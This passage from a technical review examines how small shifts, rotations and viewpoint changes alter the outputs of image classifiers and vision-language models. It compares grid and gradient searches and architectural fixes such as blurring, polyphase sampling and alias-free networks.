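With shifts of up to nine pixels, the share falls to 84% for DINOv2 and 65% for OpenCLIP. The random rate rises far less, from 2.4% to 4.1% for DINOv2, so a tester who tracked only that rate would hardly notice how many more pictures became vulnerable. These figures come from fairly easy photographs. Shifman and Weiss found DINOv2's labels less stable on ImageNet-A, a collection of unusually hard ones. They propose selecting the crop before classification as a remedy.

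### Small changes of viewpoint

Turning a camera slightly mostly shifts the image, but moving the camera around an object also reveals some surfaces and hides others. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues, 2024) studies how such changes in viewpoint affect nine foundation models, including CLIP, DINOv2 and a ConvNeXt. Foundation models are general-purpose networks whose representations other programs build on. The images included 8,200 computer-modelled household products, each rendered from 72 directions five degrees apart, and real footage of about 19,000 everyday objects.

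Each view's score is the average distance between its representation and those of the neighbouring views. A view counts as unstable if its score exceeds 97% of all scores. This definition fixes how often unstable views occur, so the result of interest is how well the models do on them. A simple classifier on top of DINOv2 was right for 95% of stable views of the rendered products and for 76% or 72% of unstable views, depending on the type.

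The 72% is for "accidental" views, in which the camera's position hides the object's shape, such as a painting seen edge-on. People would struggle with many of these too, so errors on them are weak evidence of a defect. The 76% is for views that are unusual but often leave the object recognisable. LLaVA-1.5, a model that uses CLIP to process images and describes them in words, mistook a mattress seen from an unusual angle for a computer.

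The nine models were mostly unstable on different unusual views. The average overlap between two models' sets of unstable views was 0.12, on a scale where 1 means identical sets, compared with 0.52 for accidental views. Testers would therefore have to find each model's weak viewpoints separately. Michalkiewicz and colleagues did not count how often the label changes between two views five degrees apart, so their results can't be compared with the one-pixel rates.

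### Questions about a shifted image

Vision-language models take an image and a question and answer in words. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) gives an example in which the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B was asked whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies. It answered "yes" for the original picture and "no" after the picture was shifted two pixels to the left.

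The main test used questions with a small set of possible answers. Each image was shifted cyclically by 4, 8, 12 and 16 pixels to the left and to the right, giving eight shifted copies. OpenAI's GPT-4o changed its answer on 8% of the shifted copies, and on at least one copy for 19% of images. For Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 7% and 17%. Across five open models, the share of images with at least one changed answer ranged from 11% (LLaVA-1.5-7B) to 24% (Qwen2.5-VL-3B).

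These rates look much worse than DINOv2's, but the tests differ. The shifts are larger, and the questions come from NaturalBench, which was designed to be difficult for such models. A cyclic shift also moves a strip of pixels to the opposite edge, but this is probably not the main cause of the high rates, because Rosenfeld and colleagues got almost the same rates when they instead added or cropped a border of 4 to 16 pixels. Hosted models such as GPT-4o can also give different answers to the same request, but this can't explain the similar rates for open models, which the researchers ran with random sampling turned off.

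GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are models from 2024 and early 2025, and both have had several successors. Their rates don't show whether current models are more stable.

How often a shift changes the answer also depends on the kind of question. On another collection, SEED-Bench, at least one shift changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer to 31% of questions about counting objects or reading text, compared with 14% of questions about the scene as a whole. A single stability figure for a model can therefore be misleading if its users mostly ask it to count things.

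### Stable accuracy with unstable answers

Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on newer open models in *Same Answer, Different Representations*. Cyclic shifts changed Qwen3-VL-2B's answer on 6.2% of the shifted copies. For 16.8% of images, the answer changed on at least one of the eight copies.

Shifting the images barely changed the classifier's accuracy, which fell from 61.7% to 61.4%. In 27,944 trials with shifted images, 694 correct answers became wrong and 618 wrong answers became correct. These changes nearly cancel out in the total, so accuracy alone doesn't show that a shift of a few pixels can change the answer for an individual image.

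Wani and colleagues also measured how far a change to the image moved the model's internal representation when the answer stayed the same. Shifts moved it about 4% of the typical distance between unrelated images, and rotations about 9%. The figure reached 78% when they wrote a misleading instruction on the image, such as "Answer is X". Their warning about hidden instability therefore rests mainly on the results for written instructions.

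The same caution applies to their finding that larger models are no more robust. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma-3 was more accurate on SEED-Bench than the 4-billion version (53% against 47%), but it also changed at least one answer for more of the images (67% against 47%). The changed-answer figures cover every kind of change they tried, including the written instructions, which a larger model may be more likely to follow. For Qwen2.5-VL, the larger model was more stable in the tests by Rosenfeld and colleagues, where shifts alone affected 24% of images for the 3-billion-parameter version and 17% for the 7-billion version.

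### Naming a rotation and describing a rotated scene

Vision-language models often fail to recognise how an image has been rotated. In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) rotated photographs by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees counter-clockwise and asked models to pick the angle. On the 50-image version of the test, GPT-5 recognised every upright image and 81% of the upside-down ones, but only 41% of those at 90 degrees and 59% of those at 270. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 50% at 90 degrees and 40% at 270. People scored at least 97% at all four angles.

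RotBench tests whether a model can name the angle of a rotated photograph, so failing it is not evidence that the model gives unstable answers about the content. A model whose representation was perfectly invariant to rotation would fail because it couldn't tell a sideways photograph from an upright one, yet it would describe both identically. A model could also name the angle correctly and still mistake the people in the picture for something else. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) tests a different skill, predicting how a piece of text would read after a 180-degree turn. Two Qwen models managed this in at most about 2% of cases, which also doesn't show whether rotation would change their answers about a photograph.

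Rotation also changes models' answers to questions about image content. Rosenfeld and colleagues rotated images by 30 degrees in each direction, and at least one of the two rotations changed GPT-4o's answer for 15% of images and Gemini 2.0 Flash's for 16%. Wani and colleagues found that rotation changed Qwen3-VL-2B's answer on 12.2% of rotated copies, about twice the rate for shifts.

Some of these changes may be legitimate, because rotating an image can change the correct answer to a question like "Is the squirrel climbing up?", though not to one like "Is the man wearing a gray suit?" Rosenfeld and colleagues separated the two types of question and rotated the images through a full circle in steps of 30 degrees. Answers about direction and position changed more often, but many of the other answers also changed.

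Individual failures can be severe. Mithila's master's thesis, *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026), reports that Gemma-3 described a man in a rotated portrait as an animal. A handful of selected photographs can't show how common such errors are. Even the larger tests start at 30 degrees, far more than the slight tilt of a hand-held or vehicle-mounted camera.

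## Searching whole grids of rotations and translations

Testing one fixed shift or rotation can't show whether a slightly different one would have changed the label. To find out, a tester has to search the whole range of shifts and angles she cares about. Only a few quantities vary, so she can lay a grid over that range and run the network at every grid point.

### The nearest change that alters the label

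Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, measured how far an image has to be transformed before a classifier labels it differently. Their algorithm searches a grid with steps of half a pixel in translation, 9 degrees in rotation and 0.1 in scale. It starts at the unmodified image, visits the points in order of estimated distance from it, and stops at the first one with a different label.

Shifts in pixels and rotations in degrees have no common unit, so Fawzi and Frossard measure distance by how much the picture changes. They add up the differences over many small steps between the start and end pictures, and take the path with the smallest total. Comparing only the start and end pictures would not work, because once a digit has moved clear of its old position, moving it further adds nothing to the difference.

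On CIFAR-10, a three-layer network had an error rate of 22.7%, close to the 25.0% of a two-layer network, but it tolerated much larger transformations. For pictures with an average score or lower, people could hardly tell the original from the version that changed the label. The benefit of the third layer seems to contradict Azulay and Weiss's finding that deeper layers are more sensitive to a one-pixel shift, but the CIFAR-10 networks were very shallow, and Manitest measures how far an image can change before its label changes, not how often a one-pixel shift changes the label.

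Fawzi and Frossard also tested classifiers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Training a support-vector machine, an older kind of classifier, on randomly distorted copies of the digits raised its invariance score by about 50%, above that of a convolutional network trained without distorted copies.

The algorithm stops at the first changed label, so it can't show whether the correct label returns at greater distances. A follow-up, *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (2017), searches for a small transformation that fools the classifier and uses its distance to estimate the minimum, though the true minimum may be smaller. Engstrom and colleagues question how close this estimate is, because the search follows gradients, which work poorly for rotations and shifts.

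### 775 versions of each photograph

Engstrom and colleagues set limits on rotation and shift in advance and checked whether a network failed anywhere within them. They rotated each image by up to 30 degrees either way, then shifted it by up to roughly 10% of its size in each direction, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels for ImageNet. They filled the gaps with black pixels.

The grid combines 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, giving 775 versions of each picture. On ImageNet, neighbouring points are 12 pixels or 2 degrees apart. The table gives the worst-case accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 over different sets of versions.

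| Versions tried | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unmodified photograph | 76.0% |
| One random version | 63.4% |
| 10 random versions | 47.8% |
| Grid of shifts only | 60.4% |
| Grid of rotations only | 45.0% |
| All 775 grid points | 31.4% |

The grid includes the unmodified photograph, so 59% of the photographs that the network first classified correctly received a wrong label somewhere else on the grid.

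The failures are also spread very unevenly across photographs. If every photograph had the same 37% chance of failing under a random version, only about 1% would be classified correctly in all ten independent draws. The actual figure was 48%, so some photographs must fail often and others hardly ever. Testing ten random versions takes much less work than searching the full grid, but it found roughly 63% of the failing photographs that the grid found.

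Rotations lowered accuracy more than shifts did, partly because their limit is looser. In a 299-pixel image, the size Engstrom and colleagues report, a 30-degree rotation moves the corners by about 109 pixels, while the largest diagonal shift moves every pixel by 34. People can still name the object in a photograph tilted by 30 degrees, but they would notice the tilt at once. A grid limited to a few degrees, which would better match the slight tilts of a vehicle-mounted camera, would give an accuracy above 31%.

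### Why gradient search missed most of the failures

Researchers usually search for damaging changes to individual pixels by following the gradient of the loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets worse. The gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Researchers take a small step in that direction, recalculate the gradient and repeat.

Engstrom and colleagues applied the same method to the angle and the two shifts. They started from a random version and took 200 steps, each 1% of the allowed range. This reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 63.1%, about the same as for a single random version. The method's estimate of worst-case accuracy was therefore twice the grid's.

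A gradient search can miss the rotations and shifts that cause errors because it climbs the nearest peak in the loss and stops there. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and sideways shift, they found many separate peaks, most of them too low to produce a wrong label. On MNIST there were fewer peaks, but large flat areas gave the search no direction to follow. For changes to individual pixels, earlier work had found that the peaks reach similar heights, so which one the search climbs matters little.

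Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml got the same result with other networks in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019). One of their CIFAR-10 networks was 90% accurate under gradient search but 70% accurate under grid search. Gradient search still worked well for generating difficult training examples, and their most robust networks were trained with it.

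### Scattered failures

Engstrom and colleagues also plotted which rotation angles led to a wrong label for 50 random ImageNet photographs. The failing angles did not form one unbroken interval. For example, a photograph might be classified correctly at 4 degrees, incorrectly at 6, correctly again from 8 to 18 and incorrectly at 20.

Yang and colleagues found similar patterns in 100 CIFAR-10 pictures. The failures were more scattered for networks trained on a mixture of original and transformed pictures than for networks trained only on transformed ones. In one example, the network classified a picture correctly at most angles but misclassified it as an airplane at one angle.

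Engstrom and colleagues also counted the failing points for each picture. Most pictures failed at only a few, but a sizeable minority failed at 20% or more (at least 155 of the 775). On MNIST, this was true of about 10% of the digits that the network had first classified correctly.

On ImageNet, accuracy falls from 76.0% on the original photographs to 63.4% on randomly rotated and translated versions. The network must therefore misclassify, on average, at least roughly a sixth of the versions of a photograph it originally got right. Since most photographs fail at few points, a minority that fail over large parts of the range must account for much of this average.

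A photograph from that minority is easy to catch. If the classifier gets it wrong at 20% of the grid points, ten random tries will miss the problem only about 11% of the time. For a photograph the classifier gets wrong at only 4 of the 775 points, ten tries will miss the problem about 95% of the time. Testing the full grid catches both photographs, but it can still miss a failure that occurs only between grid points.

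### Missing content and black corners

Rotating or shifting a photograph can push part of the object out of the frame, and that missing part might explain the network's error. To check this, Engstrom and colleagues gave each image a black border wide enough to keep all of its content in view. They also trained the networks on bordered images so that the border would not be new to them.

ResNet-50 did even worse on ImageNet under these conditions. It classified 73.6% of the unmodified photographs correctly, but only 15.4% correctly under every rotation and translation in the grid. Missing content therefore can't be the main cause of the failures on ImageNet.

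The result was less clear on CIFAR-10. With the border, accuracy over the grid of shifts rose from 66% to 83%, so missing content probably caused some of the failures under shifts. But accuracy over the grid of rotations fell from 25% to 12%.

The black corners are another possible problem. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, Engstrom and colleagues instead filled the gaps with a mirror image of the picture's edge. A network trained on rotated and shifted pictures with black gaps scored 60% over a grid with black gaps and 41% over one with mirrored gaps. A network trained with mirrored gaps scored 41% on the black-gap grid and 54% on the mirrored one. A network trained with both kinds came close to the better score on each grid.

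These networks thus partly learned to handle a particular filling. A tilted camera produces neither kind of filling, because it records more of the scene instead. The accuracies over the grid may therefore be lower or higher than they would be with a real camera, and these experiments don't show which.

### Training and voting

Training on randomly rotated and shifted pictures raised accuracy over the grid from 26% to 96% on MNIST and from 3% to 59% on CIFAR-10, but by less than two points on ImageNet.

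Engstrom and colleagues therefore tried a stricter method, worst-of-10 training. Each time a picture comes up in training, the program makes ten random versions, runs the network on all of them and trains on the one with the highest loss. This takes about six times as long as ordinary training. Choosing the worst of all 775 versions would be better in principle but would take far too long.

They also had the trained network label several random versions of each incoming picture, rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5%, and used the most common label as the answer. This can help when only a few scattered rotations and shifts of a photograph cause errors, because most versions still get the right label. The table gives the ImageNet results.

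| Training | Unmodified | One random version | Grid | Grid, with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% | 40.2% |
| Without random crops | 70.8% | 59.1% | 16.5% | not given |
| Random rotations and shifts | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% | 44.5% |
| Worst-of-10 | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% | 56.5% |

The random crops in standard training already double accuracy over the grid. Adding random rotations and shifts made the network more accurate on transformed photographs than on unmodified ones. Worst-of-10 training avoided this imbalance and did not reduce accuracy on unmodified photographs.

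Voting doesn't always help. It lowered the standard MNIST network's accuracy over the grid from 26% to 19%, possibly because a digit already rotated by 30 degrees can end up at 45 degrees when the program rotates it again. Voting also makes the output partly random, so the same picture can get different labels on different runs. Testing each grid point once is therefore no longer enough to show how the system will classify even those points.

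With worst-of-10 training and voting together, ResNet-50 reached 56% accuracy on ImageNet under the grid search, the best result in the study. With voting, it classified 75% of unmodified photographs correctly, so about a quarter of the photographs it got right still failed somewhere on the grid.

Training networks to resist small changes to individual pixels gave them little or no protection against rotations and translations. On MNIST, a network trained this way scored 1% over the grid, compared with 26% for a standard network.

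Yang and colleagues improved on worst-of-10 training by adding a penalty whenever the network's outputs for a picture and its transformed version differ. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy over the grid from 71% to 77% but lowered accuracy on unmodified pictures by about one point. Their best method reached 79% over the grid. They didn't test ImageNet, where random rotations and shifts had helped least.

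### How fine the grids are

A grid search can miss failures between its points, but any failure it finds is real. Accuracy over a grid can therefore overstate accuracy over the whole range, but not understate it. Engstrom and colleagues' limits for ImageNet allow 2,401 whole-pixel shifts and 61 whole-degree angles, or 146,461 versions of each photograph. Their grid tests about 0.5% of them.

Other researchers have used finer grids. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) compared vision transformers with ResNets on a grid of 2,511 points. Yang and colleagues repeated some of their own tests with 7,500 points. Michaeli and Soudry left out rotation and tested a 13 by 13 grid of cyclic shifts, first in steps of one pixel and then half a pixel. The table's ranges for their grids assume that the original position is at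 the centre.

| Grid | Images | Largest shift | Shift step | Angle step | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom and colleagues | ImageNet | 24 pixels | 12 pixels | 2° | 775 |
| Bhojanapalli and colleagues | ImageNet | 16 pixels | 4 pixels | 2° | 2,511 |
| Yang and colleagues, coarse | CIFAR, SVHN | 3 pixels | 1.5 pixels | 2° | 775 |
| Yang and colleagues, fine | CIFAR, SVHN | 3 pixels | 0.67 pixels | 0.8° | 7,500 |
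| Michaeli and Soudry, whole-pixel | ImageNet | 6 pixels | 1 pixel | none | 169 |
| Michaeli and Soudry, half-pixel | ImageNet | 3 pixels | 0.5 pixels | none | 169 |

Bhojanapalli and colleagues suspected that transformers would be especially sensitive to shifts smaller than a patch, so they chose a range of shifts that spans their largest patches, which are 32 pixels wide. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the attack reduced the accuracy of both kinds of network. Transformers with 16-pixel patches were about as robust as ResNets of similar size, but those with 32-pixel patches were much less robust.

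The subsampling factor alone can't explain this difference. A typical ResNet also subsamples by a factor of 32 in total, but gradually, with other layers in between, while a transformer with 32-pixel patches does it in one step. That may be why the ResNets did better.

Yang and colleagues tested the effect of grid resolution most directly, by running their coarse and fine grids on the same kinds of network. The finer grid lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 0.8 points on SVHN (photographed house numbers) and by 1.3 to 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They considered this difference small enough to keep using the coarse grid.

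That is reasonable for comparing training methods, but the same numbers are less reassuring about whether a picture is safe throughout the range. One CIFAR-100 network fell from 35.9% to 33.6%, so at least 6% of the pictures that had passed all 775 tests failed on the finer grid. The true share may be higher, because the fine grid doesn't contain the coarse one. If both are evenly spaced and include their end points, they share only 12 points, and a picture that fails only at one of the other coarse points can pass all 7,500 fine ones. All of these networks had been through worst-of-10 training, so the results don't show how many more failures a finer grid would find in an ordinary network.

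It is also unclear whether the result carries over to ImageNet. The 12-pixel steps on ImageNet are about the same share of the image's width as the 1.5-pixel steps on CIFAR-10. But according to the theory of aliasing, the effect of a shift depends on where it places a feature relative to the network's sampling grid, and therefore on the number of pixels shifted. In a network that subsamples by 32, five shifts in each direction cover 25 of the 1,024 possible positions. Rotation moves different parts of the image by different amounts, so it covers some of the other positions, but not systematically.

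Small shifts cause many failures on ImageNet. Michaeli and Soudry tested two sizes of XCiT, a transformer that also contains convolutions. The larger one classified 82.0% of unmodified photographs correctly, but only 70.9% at every shift in the whole-pixel grid and 71.3% at every shift in the half-pixel grid. For the smaller one, the figures were 70.4%, 50.9% and 52.9%. The half-pixel grid covers half the range of shifts, yet accuracy fell almost as much. If the grids are centred on the original position, most of the vulnerable photographs must therefore fail within about 3 pixels of it.

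A grid with 12-pixel steps includes no such shift except a shift of zero. It also omits the one-pixel crop shifts that changed ResNet-50's label in Shifman and Weiss's study. So the true worst-case accuracy of Engstrom and colleagues' ResNet-50 is probably below 31%, though it may not be far below, because a photograph that fails under a tiny shift is likely to fail at one of the 775 grid points too.

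### Between the grid points

A tester can try every whole-pixel shift within a few pixels, so a search limited to those shifts can be complete. Angles and fractional-pixel shifts vary continuously, so even a finer grid leaves untested versions between the tested ones.

Ruling out errors between grid points requires a limit on how fast the network's output can change. Suppose the correct label leads the runner-up by 0.3 at 4 degrees and again at 6 degrees. If the lead can't change by more than 0.2 per degree, it is at least 0.1 at 5 degrees, and the label is right over the whole interval. If the lead can change by 0.5 per degree, it could be −0.2 at 5 degrees, and the network would be wrong there. The grid results are the same in both cases, so a grid search can't establish the limit. Some other methods can prove one for a given network.

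The computation required also grows quickly as grids get finer. Halving the step size for both shifts and the angle multiplies the number of points by about eight, and adding a fourth quantity, such as scale, with ten values multiplies it by ten.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, try to save effort by choosing which points to test as they go. Their tool, GeoRobust, treats the allowed rotations, shifts and changes of scale as a box and measures the correct label's lead at the centre. It then divides the box into thirds along each side, measures the lead in the new parts and continues with those that are large or have a small lead. Most of its tests are therefore near suspected failures, but it also returns to unexplored parts. For ResNet-50, it took a few seconds per photograph on average.

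Wang and colleagues tested 18 ImageNet classifiers with GeoRobust and found that networks with more parameters tended to be more robust. Adding layers seemed to help more than widening existing ones.

The provable guarantee claimed for GeoRobust's search is weaker than it sounds. If the network's output changes at a limited rate, the search will come within a small tolerance of the worst version after a finite number of tests, but that number can be as large as for a full grid. With four quantities and three rounds of division, it is 531,441. A user who stops earlier gets an estimate of how bad the worst version could be, which GeoRobust calculates from the slopes between the points it has tested. If the steepest of these slopes is well below the network's true maximum, the estimate is too optimistic, and a narrow range of failing angles can go unnoticed.

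## What happens when the architecture is repaired

If aliasing makes labels change under small shifts, a network without aliasing should keep its labels. To improve classifiers, several researchers have built networks that reduce or avoid aliasing. Comparing these networks with ordinary ones of the same design, on the same shifts, also tests whether aliasing explains the label changes.

### Blurring before subsampling

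Early convolutional networks blurred crudely before subsampling, by averaging neighbouring values. Designers later switched to max pooling, which gave better accuracy. Zhang combines blurring with max pooling. Max pooling with a stride of 2 is equivalent to taking the largest value in a small window at every position and then keeping every second result. Only the second step causes aliasing, so Zhang applies the blur just before it.

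Suppose a row of values repeats the pattern 0, 0, 1, 1. Taking the larger of each value and its right-hand neighbour gives the repeating pattern 0, 1, 1, 1. Over eight positions, keeping every second value gives either 0, 1, 0, 1, which sums to 2, or 1, 1, 1, 1, which sums to 4, depending on the starting point. Blurring first with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 changes these samples to 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 or 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which both sum to 3. For a strided convolution, Zhang runs the convolution and the ReLU at every position, then blurs and subsamples.

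On ImageNet, the strongest blur raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.2% to 77.0% and its consistency between two random crops of a photograph from 89.2% to 91.3%. Doubling the number of layers without blurring raised consistency to only 89.8%. The blur removed only about a fifth of the disagreements between crops. The theory predicts a partial result, because each ReLU can recreate the high frequencies that the blur has removed. Zhang also left ResNet-50's first strided convolution unblurred, because running it at full resolution would take too much computation.

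The effect was larger on CIFAR-10 with cyclic shifts. A longer blur raised a VGG network's consistency from 88.1% to 98.1% without training on shifted images. The same network without the blur reached 96.6% when trained on shifted images.

Any smoothing might make a network more stable, even without preventing aliasing. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this by also adding their filters where, in theory, they aren't needed, and performance fell. They object that Zhang's blur comes right after the ReLU and so also smooths the nonlinearity, which makes it hard to attribute the blur's effect to reduced aliasing alone. They instead delay the blur until the next subsampling step, and they report better results than Zhang's with fewer and smaller filters.

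Ordinary training doesn't seem to produce this remedy by itself. Ribeiro and Schön (2021), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, found that a trained classifier could have implemented anti-aliasing filters, but aliasing still occurred in its intermediate layers. When Zhang let training adjust the weights of a five-value blur, consistency fell from 98.4% to 97.3%. *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets* (2020) has the network predict a different blur for each part of the image, so it can smooth some places more than others.

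### Letting the image choose the sampling grid

Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, leave the aliasing in place and change which values the network keeps. With a stride of 2, a feature map contains four possible sampling grids, because the network can start on an even or odd row and an even or odd column. When the image moves by one pixel, the four sets of values stay the same but switch places. An ordinary network always uses the same grid, so it then keeps a different set of values.

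Adaptive polyphase sampling adds up the squared values on each grid and keeps the grid with the largest total. In the earlier row with a single 1 at position 4, the even positions contain the 1 and the odd positions only zeros, so the method keeps the even ones. If the 1 moves to position 5, it keeps the odd ones. Later layers receive the same numbers both times, apart from a possible shift, so a ReLU has no difference to amplify. Global average pooling then removes the shift.

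Chaman and Dokmanić trained versions of ResNet-18 on ImageNet without shifted pictures and tested them with cyclic shifts of up to 32 pixels.

| Subsampling | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.9% | 80.4% |
| Strongest blur | 66.9% | 87.9% |
| Polyphase | 67.1% | 100% |

Consistency was perfect even before training, so it comes from the architecture rather than the learned weights. The rare exceptions occur when two grids have equal totals, which makes the choice between them arbitrary. This happened for 2 of 50,000 images when the researchers combined the method with a mild blur. The extra arithmetic increased the time per image from about 8 to 12 milliseconds.

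The network's label no longer depends on the position of the image, even though the values it keeps are still aliased. Aliasing is therefore only part of the reason that labels change. It makes the values differ from one grid to another, but this difference changes the output only because an ordinary network always uses the same grid.

*Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) gives the extreme example of a network that always outputs zeros, which is consistent but not accurate. In Chaman and Dokmanić's more practical test on upside-down CIFAR-10 pictures, the polyphase network was still 100% consistent but only 45% accurate, so it gave more than half of the pictures a wrong label and kept that label at every offset. With blurring, consistency fell from 98.2% on upright pictures to 89.2% on upside-down ones, and with training on shifted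 pictures it fell from 97.8% to 84.9%. Both drops fit Azulay and Weiss's view that invariance learned from examples holds mainly for pictures similar to those examples.

The guarantee also depends on image size. Images 30 pixels wide shrink to 15 positions after one subsampling step, and a cyclic shift of an odd-length row mixes even and odd positions where the row wraps around. Consistency on these images was 98.1%.

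### Removing aliasing from the nonlinear steps

A moving camera rarely shifts an image by a whole number of pixels. After a half-pixel shift, each new pixel is sampled between two old ones, so none of the four grids contains the original values and polyphase sampling cannot recover them. *Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) handles fractional shifts by removing the aliasing. It modifies ConvNeXt and replaces each blur with an ideal filter, which converts the feature map into frequencies, sets those above the limit to zero and converts it back.

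That leaves the high frequencies from nonlinear steps. The sharp corner of a ReLU creates frequencies without any upper limit, so no finite grid can represent its output exactly. Squaring a signal, by contrast, at most doubles its highest frequency. Michaeli and colleagues therefore replace the usual nonlinearity with a learned polynomial, a₀ + a₁x + a₂x², and apply it in four steps:

1. Resample the feature map onto a finer grid.
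2. Apply the polynomial to every value.
3. Remove all frequencies above the original limit.
4. Return to the original grid.

For a quadratic polynomial, the finer grid needs only 1.5 times as many samples in each direction. If the original frequency limit is 1, squaring produces frequencies up to 2, and the finer grid can represent those up to 1.5. Aliasing reflects anything higher around 1.5, so a frequency of 1.8 appears as 1.2 and 2 appears as 1. All the false frequencies therefore lie between 1 and 1.5, and the third step removes them.

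ConvNeXt also rescales the values at each position by a different factor, which is another source of aliasing. Michaeli and colleagues instead use one factor for the whole layer, which slightly reduces accuracy. They prove that the modified network gives the same output under any cyclic shift, including shifts by a fraction of a pixel made with ideal interpolation.

### The alias-free transformer

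Michaeli and Soudry applied the same approach to the transformer XCiT. Their Alias-Free ViT omits the positional encoding and uses attention whose output shifts with the input. It shrinks the image gradually through several convolutions, with a filter before each reduction. This avoids the severe blur that would be needed to cut the image into patches in one step with a stride of 16.

The repaired XCiT keeps the original nonlinearity, GELU (a smooth relative of the ReLU), because polynomials reduced the smaller model's accuracy from 70.4% to 65.8%. Resampling and filtering around the GELU removes most of its aliasing but not all, so the model has no exact guarantee. The table compares three versions of the larger model. Worst-case accuracy is measured over the 169 cyclic shifts in each of the two grids described earlier.

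| XCiT-Small | Accuracy | Worst case, whole-pixel shifts | Worst case, half-pixel grid | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0% | 70.9% | 71.3% | 69 hours |
| Polyphase | 81.3% | 81.3% | 78.2% | 98 hours |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 81.3% | 81.1% | 487 hours |

The ordinary model loses 11.1 points under whole-pixel shifts, the alias-free model loses 0.5 and the polyphase model loses none. For cyclic shifts, this is strong evidence that subsampling and aliasing cause most of the failures. The comparison doesn't fully isolate aliasing, because the alias-free model also differs in its normalisation, positional encoding and training batch size.

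Whole-pixel shifts don't affect the polyphase model, so the 169 shifts in the half-pixel grid effectively test it on only four cases: no shift, half a pixel sideways, half a pixel vertically, or both. The model still lost 3.1 points, and Michaeli and Soudry expect it to lose more under arbitrary fractional shifts.

The alias-free model took seven times as long to train as the ordinary one, or about 20 days instead of 3 on eight graphics processors. The repaired models used smaller training batches, which may account for some of the difference. But the alias-free model also took five times as long as the polyphase model, which used the same batch size. Michaeli and Soudry attribute the slowdown mainly to the conversions to and from frequencies, which current graphics processors seem to handle inefficiently.

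### Why cyclic guarantees don't cover a turning camera

The proofs cover only exact shifted copies of an image, so they don't apply when a camera turns and a new strip of the scene enters the picture. Shifting a crop sideways by one pixel replaces only 1 of 224 columns, but the proofs don't limit how much that new column can change the classifier's output.

In polyphase sampling, a small change at the edge can affect the whole feature map. Suppose the squared values add up to 500 on one grid and 499 on another. If a new column adds 2 to the second total, the network switches to that grid, and every value it passes on may change. Cyclic convolution causes a different problem. It treats the left and right edges as neighbours, so it combines the new column with unrelated content from the opposite side.

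Chaman and Dokmanić tested CIFAR-10 networks on shifted crops of black-bordered pictures, and went back to ordinary zero padding inside the networks. The polyphase version of ResNet-18 was 95.1% consistent in this test, down from 100% under cyclic shifts. The version with the strongest blur also scored 95.1%, the ordinary version scored 90.8%, and combining polyphase sampling with the blur gave 96.3%.

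Shifman and Weiss tested the alias-free convolutional network with crop shifts that brought in real scene content. At least one of the eight one-pixel shifts changed the network's label for 2.7% of images, compared with 10.2% for ConvNeXt-T, an ordinary network of the same family. With shifts of up to nine pixels, the figures were 12.3% and 24.8%. The repair still made labels much more stable under shifts that its guarantee doesn't cover, although the alias-free network was less accurate in this test (74.9% against 78.3%).

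Shifman and Weiss report a less favourable figure in their summary, where they say that a realistic one-pixel shift can fool such networks 11% of the time. This seems to refer to how often the nearest image changed (10.2% of photographs), not how often the label did.

Michaeli and Soudry report that the Alias-Free ViT had better worst-case accuracy under crop shifts of up to six pixels than the ordinary and polyphase versions and three other transformers. The standard vision transformer lost the most accuracy.

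### Selecting a crop before classification

Shifman and Weiss's method, Robust Inference by Crop Selection, leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to give it the same pixels after every shift. It scores every 140-by-140-pixel window in a 224-by-224-pixel image. It then selects the highest-scoring window among those that outscore their eight neighbours, and passes only that window to the classifier.

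This works because two slightly shifted crops of a scene contain mostly the same windows. A window's score depends only on its pixels and involves no randomness when the system runs, so a window that appears in both crops gets the same score in each. If the same window is selected from both, the classifier receives identical input and returns the same label. Voting over random versions does not guarantee this.

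The score doesn't have to locate the object. One of Shifman and Weiss's two versions multiplies the window by a fixed pattern of random numbers, sums the products and takes the remainder after a division. The other uses a "Mexican hat" filter, which responds to regions that stand out from their surroundings.

Counting windows shows how often the same one should win. A 224-pixel image has 85 window positions in each direction. All its copies shifted by up to one pixel together contain 87 × 87 different windows, and 83 × 83 of these appear in every copy. If the best window is equally likely to be anywhere, it lies in the shared area with probability (83/87)², or about 91%. In general, for an image n pixels wide, a window k pixels wide and shifts of up to Δ pixels,

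probability that no shift changes the label ≥ ((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))²

The bound falls to 42% for shifts of up to nine pixels. It is an average over images and assumes that the highest-scoring windows are evenly spread, which may not be true of a real filter. It guarantees nothing for an individual photograph, because a strip that the shift brings into the picture can always complete a higher-scoring window.

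The table shows results for the Mexican-hat version on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. "Label changed" is the share of images whose label changed under at least one crop shift of one pixel.

| Network | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with selection | Label changed, alone | Label changed, with selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
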